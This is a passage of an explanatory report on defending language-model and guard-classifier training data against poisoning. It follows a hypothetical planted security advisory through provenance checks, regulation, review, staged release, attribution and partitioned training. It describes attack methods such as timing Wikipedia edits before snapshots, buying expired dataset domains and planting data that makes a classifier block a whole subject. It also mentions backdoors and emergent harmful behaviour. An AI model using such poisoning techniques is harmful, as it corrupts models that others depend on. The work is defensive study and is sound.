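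The filter combines two models. The first uses the post's length, age, votes and links, and the author's history on the site. The second compares the post's security vocabulary with that of credible and non-credible posts. On a balanced set of 506 posts, where guessing would be right half the time, the first model was right 58 percent of the time, the second 67 percent and the combination 71.5 percent. For both credible and non-credible posts, the combination misclassified between a quarter and a third.

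An error rate that high makes the filter more useful for sorting posts than for deciding what a model learns. An attacker can also acquire its best signals. Posts were rated more credible if they were long, linked to a reputable site and came from an active account, so someone planting an advisory would need to link to a news story and spend some time building up an account. Older posts were also rated more credible, which is a drawback in a system meant to catch new threats early.

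VeraCTI, described by Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, does more to check what a report contains. Its software extracts the main statements, searches the web for articles that support or contradict them, and looks up any internet addresses, file hashes and flaw identifiers in outside databases. A language model then estimates how likely the report is to be false:

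probability ≈ f(α · source + β · corroboration + γ · indicators + δ · consistency)

"Indicators" are the technical traces that the databases can confirm, and "consistency" is the model's assessment of whether the report makes sense internally. The formula is less exact than it looks because nobody sets the four weights. They depend implicitly on how the language model applies its instructions, so it might weigh two similar reports differently.

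The researchers tested VeraCTI on 150 reports, 50 of each kind.

| Report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Written by a language model | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Genuine with details altered | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

These figures are much better than the Reddit filter's, but the two tests used different material and are not directly comparable. The third row, altered reports, matters most for planted documents. An attacker can make an altered report by copying a real advisory and changing the version number. VeraCTI failed to identify 11 of the 50 altered reports and had the most trouble when the changes were small. Fully invented reports got through when they included facts it could verify.

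### The first report of a real threat

VeraCTI also rejected six of the 50 genuine reports. According to Janku and colleagues, these often described emerging threats that other sources had not yet covered, or contained few technical indicators. VeraCTI's database checks make this worse, because an address that is missing from every database counts against the report, and careful attackers use new addresses.

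AuthRank has the same problem. An honest researcher who discovers a flaw but has never published starts with no support and no author bonus, just like the person who planted the Fernpost advisory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a real drawback in a field where first disclosures matter most, and that they did not measure how many true reports their score would suppress.

Requiring corroboration could make a firm discard many true warnings, because most unsupported reports are probably honest. If 95 of every 100 uncorroborated first reports are true and five are planted, a firm that discards all of them keeps out the five but loses 95 warnings. The requirement therefore fits poorly with a pipeline meant to take in reports quickly.

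Corroboration can also be false, as with the Pravda network's many websites and the journal article that cited bixonimania. Two reports count as independent evidence only if their authors got their information separately. For Fernpost, the useful second source would be someone who installed version 4.2 and ran the attack against it.

### Hashes, signatures and dates

Checking whether a report has been changed or copied gives more certain answers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A digital signature combines a hash with the signer's secret key, so anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

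These tools are central to *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced the guidance on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and recommended it to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

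The guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger of training data, so staff can add entries but cannot quietly alter old ones. Whoever revises an item signs the new version, and the ledger stores it as a separate entry. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

Hashes work well against attackers who buy expired domains that a dataset still links to. The NSA guidance says that for one image dataset, enough domains for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. If the dataset's makers publish a hash of each original item, a developer can check each download against its hash and discard any that have changed.

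This doesn't help with an ordinary web crawl, where no trusted original exists and legitimate pages change all the time. The guidance suggests relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. That makes an attack harder but has the same drawbacks as corroboration. The guidance also advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid it until better ways to establish trust exist, though few developers of large language models could do so.

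Hashes don't help with the Fernpost advisory either, because it was false from the start. A signature on the dataset would guarantee only that the false advisory is still there, unaltered. The guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits that are attached to the file. They help establish where the content came from but cannot show by themselves that it is true.

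It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. This may dilute a false belief, but the experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues suggest that it is unreliable against backdoors.

### Standards and the EU's AI Act

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks for a simpler record. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time of collection. The code asks for this because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and the developer then needs to find out whether its own dataset contains it.

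The European standards body ETSI adopted the same rule almost word for word in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which also recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good version. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard.

An address and a collection date are a low minimum. If a firm collects a page on 3 March and the author edits it on 4 March, those details don't show which version the model was trained on. A stored copy or a hash of the collected page would identify the version. The standard requires developers to publish hashes for model components they share, but not for each page of training data.

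The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning directly. Under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provision doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer could meet it with provenance records, other checks or both.

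"High-risk" covers only certain products and listed uses, so an assistant that answers questions about file-sharing software would probably fall outside it. The rules are also not in force yet, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

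### Removing everything made from one document

Suppose the security firm learns on Friday that the Fernpost advisory is false. Searching its guard classifier's training data for "Fernpost" may find very little, because a language model turned the advisory into general requests to check backup scripts. If the firm recorded what it made from each document, it can work forwards from the advisory instead:

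1. Staff look up the advisory's address and hash. They also search for similar text at other addresses, since the pipeline may have collected the advisory from two databases.
2. The records list everything made from those copies. In this case that is 200 of the 4,000 examples in the latest batch, plus the detection rule.
3. Staff check what the rule affected. Say it matched 50 of the other 3,800 examples and led the labelling software to mark them as attacks. Those prompts came from honest sources, so a search by source would miss them, but their labels depend on the advisory.
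4. The firm withdraws the rule, deletes the 200 examples and has the 50 labelled again.
5. It returns to the last saved model that had trained on none of this material and retrains on the remaining 3,800 examples.

The third step goes beyond most of the guidance. The firm must record the evidence behind each label as well as the origin of each text, and do the same for anything else the advisory influenced, including test questions. If the test set still lists 4.2 as the correct answer, the repaired assistant will appear to have become worse.

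The fifth step depends on how the firm trains its models. If each model starts from the previous one, as at Sangfor, the firm may have to go back several versions and repeat every later round without the bad examples. ALAS stores source addresses, which would help with the first two steps, but its operator would also need to remove Fernpost from the list of mastered topics.

A firm can do this only for its own models. The NSA guidance warns that bad data can also affect any model built on a compromised one, and recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poisoning. VLAI's operators publish a new model every day, so a user who downloaded and adapted Tuesday's version would need to hear about the false record, know which version they had used and repeat their training.

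## Human review, delay and testing before release

Even if a firm knows where the Fernpost advisory came from, someone still has to check whether version 4.2 is safe. People are bad at spotting text written by a model, which is one check a firm might ask of them.

In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) showed 100 short threat descriptions to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. Half were real, and the other half came from TinyLlama, a model small enough for the researchers to fine-tune on a desktop computer. The participants were right 49.95 percent of the time on average, and the best scored 61 percent. They recognised about 29 of the 50 real texts but only 21 of the 50 generated ones.

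The researchers had picked TinyLlama's most realistic output, so a random sample would probably have been easier to recognise. But Jia and colleagues cite another study with a similar result. *Can LLM-generated misinformation be detected* (2025), by Huang, Sun and colleagues (not the team that planted the jailbreaks), concluded that people could not recognise generated threat intelligence, whatever their background.

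Some software did better on Pietrzak and colleagues' 100 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 85 percent, but GPT-4o got only 52 percent. The researchers' own detector caught all 50 generated texts but also flagged 16 of the 50 real ones.

The participants were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was true. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use here, because an attacker can write a false advisory by hand and an honest researcher can have a model draft a true one.

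### Checking the claim itself

A reviewer can check the Fernpost advisory by installing version 4.2 and running the attack. If the attack works, the advisory is wrong about 4.2. If it fails, the reviewer may have set it up badly, so they should first confirm that it works on an older version that everyone agrees is vulnerable. Software can do some of this work, as Fang and colleagues showed with published jailbreaks.

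Other claims are harder to test. A reviewer can't rerun an attack to find out which country ordered it, and may not own the industrial equipment that a report describes. A false conclusion can also come with true evidence. In the blog post that Jia and colleagues wrote to pass off an attacker's web domain as harmless, the invented author points out that none of 98 VirusTotal scanners had flagged the domain. A reviewer who looked it up before the attack could well get the same result, because the attacker would not have used it yet.

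### Giving others time to object

Waiting before training on new text helps if somebody finds the error in the meantime. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much waiting could help on Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers train on saved copies of Wikipedia, and a bad edit captured in a copy stays there even if volunteers undo it on the live site minutes later.

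Wikipedia saved its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would reach a given article. An attacker would need to edit the article just before then, so that volunteers had little time to undo the change. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2 percent, and the highest was 25.3 percent. They based these estimates on past edits and made none of their own, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

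They proposed two remedies:

- **Copy the articles in random order.** Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit. If the copying took 24 hours and the attacker could not predict the order, about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a single edit.
- **Hold the copy before releasing it.** Trusted moderators' corrections from the holding period would go into the final version. Extending the period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

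Neither remedy would work as well for articles that few people watch, or for changes too subtle for a reader to notice.

Carlini and colleagues also recommended adding hashes to datasets that list web addresses, but checking them can discard a lot of usable data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. A strict check would throw away the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison this dataset or a much larger one, and found none.

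The Wikipedia figures depend on volunteers who watch for bad edits. An obscure security blog may have no such readers, so a false advisory there could go unchallenged for a week. A firm that holds back a report should use the delay to contact Fernpost's makers, test the reported attack and collect the page again in case the author has corrected it.

### A quick rule first, retraining later

Waiting leaves customers exposed if the attack is real. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco uses detection rules as temporary protection while it retrains its classifiers. For Fernpost, the firm could add a rule on Monday that matches the attack code in the three sample prompts, then spend the week checking the advisory. If the advisory proves false, staff can withdraw the rule, and no model will have trained on the report.

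The rule gives weaker protection than retraining because an attacker can reword the prompt. The firm should leave the rule's matches out of its training labels until someone has confirmed the report, so that the temporary rule does not influence the next classifier.

The firm could treat its assistant the same way. It could make the new advisory available through retrieval, marked as unconfirmed, and train on it only after the check. Blocking the page would then be enough to undo a mistake.

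### Cisco's staged release

Cisco designed its release process mainly to prevent accidents. Swanda and colleagues mention security companies whose faulty updates broke their customers' systems. Cisco never alters a version of its guard product after release. It installs the new version beside the old one and moves customers across over several days or weeks:

1. Software runs the new version on a selected set of stored prompts. Threat analysts and the classifier's developers study where its decisions differ from those of the current version.
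2. Staff correct systematic errors, for example by changing detection rules.
3. The new version runs in shadow mode in the live system, which means that its decisions are recorded but do not affect customers.
4. Staff compare the two versions' false positive rates, their recall and the share of all prompts they flag.
5. Cisco gradually moves customers to the new version and can return them to the old one if something goes wrong.

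This would limit the damage from a planted advisory, since only a few customers would get the poisoned classifier at first and Cisco could quickly switch them back. But testing could miss the poisoning when Cisco can't use real customer prompts, because the synthetic or stored ones it uses instead may include few requests to check a backup script. The second step could also hide poisoning. If staff write a rule to stop the classifier from blocking those requests, the planted examples remain in the training data and can affect the next version too.

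### Why the overall error rate can look normal

Suppose a classifier receives a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. Law questions make up 0.5 percent of these prompts. An attacker then poisons the classifier so that it blocks 98 percent of law questions, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment with planted jailbreaks.

| Harmless prompts | Number per day | Blocked before | Blocked after |
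|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 50 | 4,900 |
| Everything else | 995,000 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1.0%) | 14,850 (1.5%) |

Lawyers can hardly use the product any more, but the overall false positive rate has risen by only half a percentage point. A company might accept that increase in exchange for catching more attacks.

The first step of Cisco's process has a better chance of revealing the problem. All 4,850 newly blocked prompts are about law, so an analyst who read 20 of them would see the pattern. A narrower attack is harder to spot. If requests to check backup scripts are 0.01 percent of traffic, blocking 98 percent of them adds 97 wrongful blocks to the usual 10,000. Ordinary differences between two versions could easily hide an increase that small.

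Testing each subject separately takes few prompts because the effect within the subject is so large. A firm could write 20 harmless prompts for each of 500 subjects and investigate any subject in which the classifier blocks four or more. If a healthy classifier blocks 1 percent of harmless prompts in every subject, about one in 50 runs of the full 500-subject test would produce a false alarm. In the weakest of Huang and colleagues' subject attacks, 47 percent of the subject's questions were blocked. The test would catch an attack of that strength more than 99 percent of the time.

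Real classifiers are stricter on some subjects than others, as Anthropic's was on biology, so the firm should compare the new version's result on each subject with the previous version's, rather than apply one limit to all subjects.

Planted jailbreaks can also target formats and names. A firm can test for this with pairs of prompts. For example, it could ask the same question in plain text and in JSON, or ask for the same help with Fernpost and with a rival program. If the classifier blocks only one prompt in a pair, the subject can't be the reason.

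No fixed list of tests will cover every program an attacker might choose, but the firm knows which documents it has just collected. It could write a few harmless requests about each product and task they mention, including backup scripts in Fernpost. It could also ask the assistant in several ways which version fixes the flaw and compare the answers with the makers' release notes. These tests would still miss a backdoor whose trigger phrase only the attacker knows.

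### Tracing a fault back to its training examples

When a test finds a fault, the firm needs to know which examples caused it. Provenance records help if staff already suspect a document. Training data attribution starts from the model's behaviour and estimates how much each training example contributed to it.

Many attribution methods use gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If a planted example and a bad answer have similar gradients, training on the example probably makes the answer more likely. A simple score multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results:

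score = g(training example) · g(bad answer)

Calculating this for a large dataset used to take too much computing power. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients and used only the model's last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 secure ones against those answers. For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

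Suppose the method worked equally well on a batch with 200 planted examples and 3,800 honest ones. About 510 honest examples would score higher than the average planted one at Mistral's rate, and about 1,500 at Qwen's. Staff could use the ranking to decide what to read first, but they couldn't just delete the top 200.

A firm willing to lose legitimate data could delete more. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 percent of a public fine-tuning dataset that scored closest to unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22 percent less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak method and mostly kept their abilities. No attacker had planted the removed examples, so the result doesn't show how well the scoring would find planted ones.

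Studies of poisoned data usually have to plant their own examples, because nobody knows which examples in a real dataset are poisoned. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted harmful examples, backdoors and false knowledge. The results of such tests also depend on how the investigator describes the fault. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted some examples with wrong answers and others whose explanations did not match their answers, and the best description for finding one kind was not the best for the other. For Fernpost, searching for the examples that made the assistant answer "4.2" might turn up different ones from searching for those that changed its explanation.

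*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim about what influenced a model. A firm that wants to blame a particular source should retrain the model without the suspected examples and check whether the fault disappears.

### Training separate models on separate data

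Unlike attribution, which helps after an attack, partitioned training tries to limit in advance how much any attacker can change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed calculation on each example assigns it to a part, so adding or removing one example can change only one classifier's vote.

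For a guard classifier with two labels, the number of added or removed examples that a decision is certain to survive is:

ρ = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winning label, n₂ is the number for the other label, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the other label and 0 otherwise. Suppose 40 of 50 classifiers label a law question harmless, 10 label it unsafe, and a tie counts as unsafe. Then ρ is 14. Even if an attacker changes 14 votes, the question still passes by 26 to 24, however cleverly the attacker writes the examples.

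The cost is that each classifier learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images:

| Images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes that at least half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None (under half were classified correctly) |

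An intake pipeline could also break the guarantee, because it turns one document into many examples. If the Fernpost advisory became 200 examples and the firm assigned each one separately, they would land in nearly all of the 50 parts. The firm would need to assign everything made from the advisory to the same part, so that it could affect only one vote. It would also need to stop the advisory from influencing labels elsewhere, for example through a detection rule. The firm could still mistake an attacker with many accounts for many sources.

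Language models add another difficulty because each word they write affects the words that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method by having the models vote on each token or phrase. In one experiment, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The combined system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system choose a different valid tool call.

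Running all 500 models one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. More chips would shorten the wait but cost more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

The guarantees for ordinary text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split the training data into 20 parts to train models on people's preferences between answers. With one changed example, the basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer, and with nine, it could guarantee less than one token on average. Guarantees that the model would not produce a particular harmful answer covered more tokens, about 20 to 25 with one changed example.

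Voting helped more in practice than the guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker also manipulated 10 percent of the preference data to make models bring up chosen subjects, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 49 percent of the time against a single model but less than 6 percent of the time against the 20 voting models. These experiments used models of one to four billion parameters and covered only fine-tuning. If someone had poisoned the original model during pretraining, all the voting models would have started with the same fault.

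Limiting each source's influence is a drawback in a pipeline meant to learn about new threats. If an honest researcher publishes the only report of a new attack, a firm that assigns each source to a single classifier will train only one of its 50 classifiers on that report. The other 49 may still classify the attack as harmless and outvote that one.
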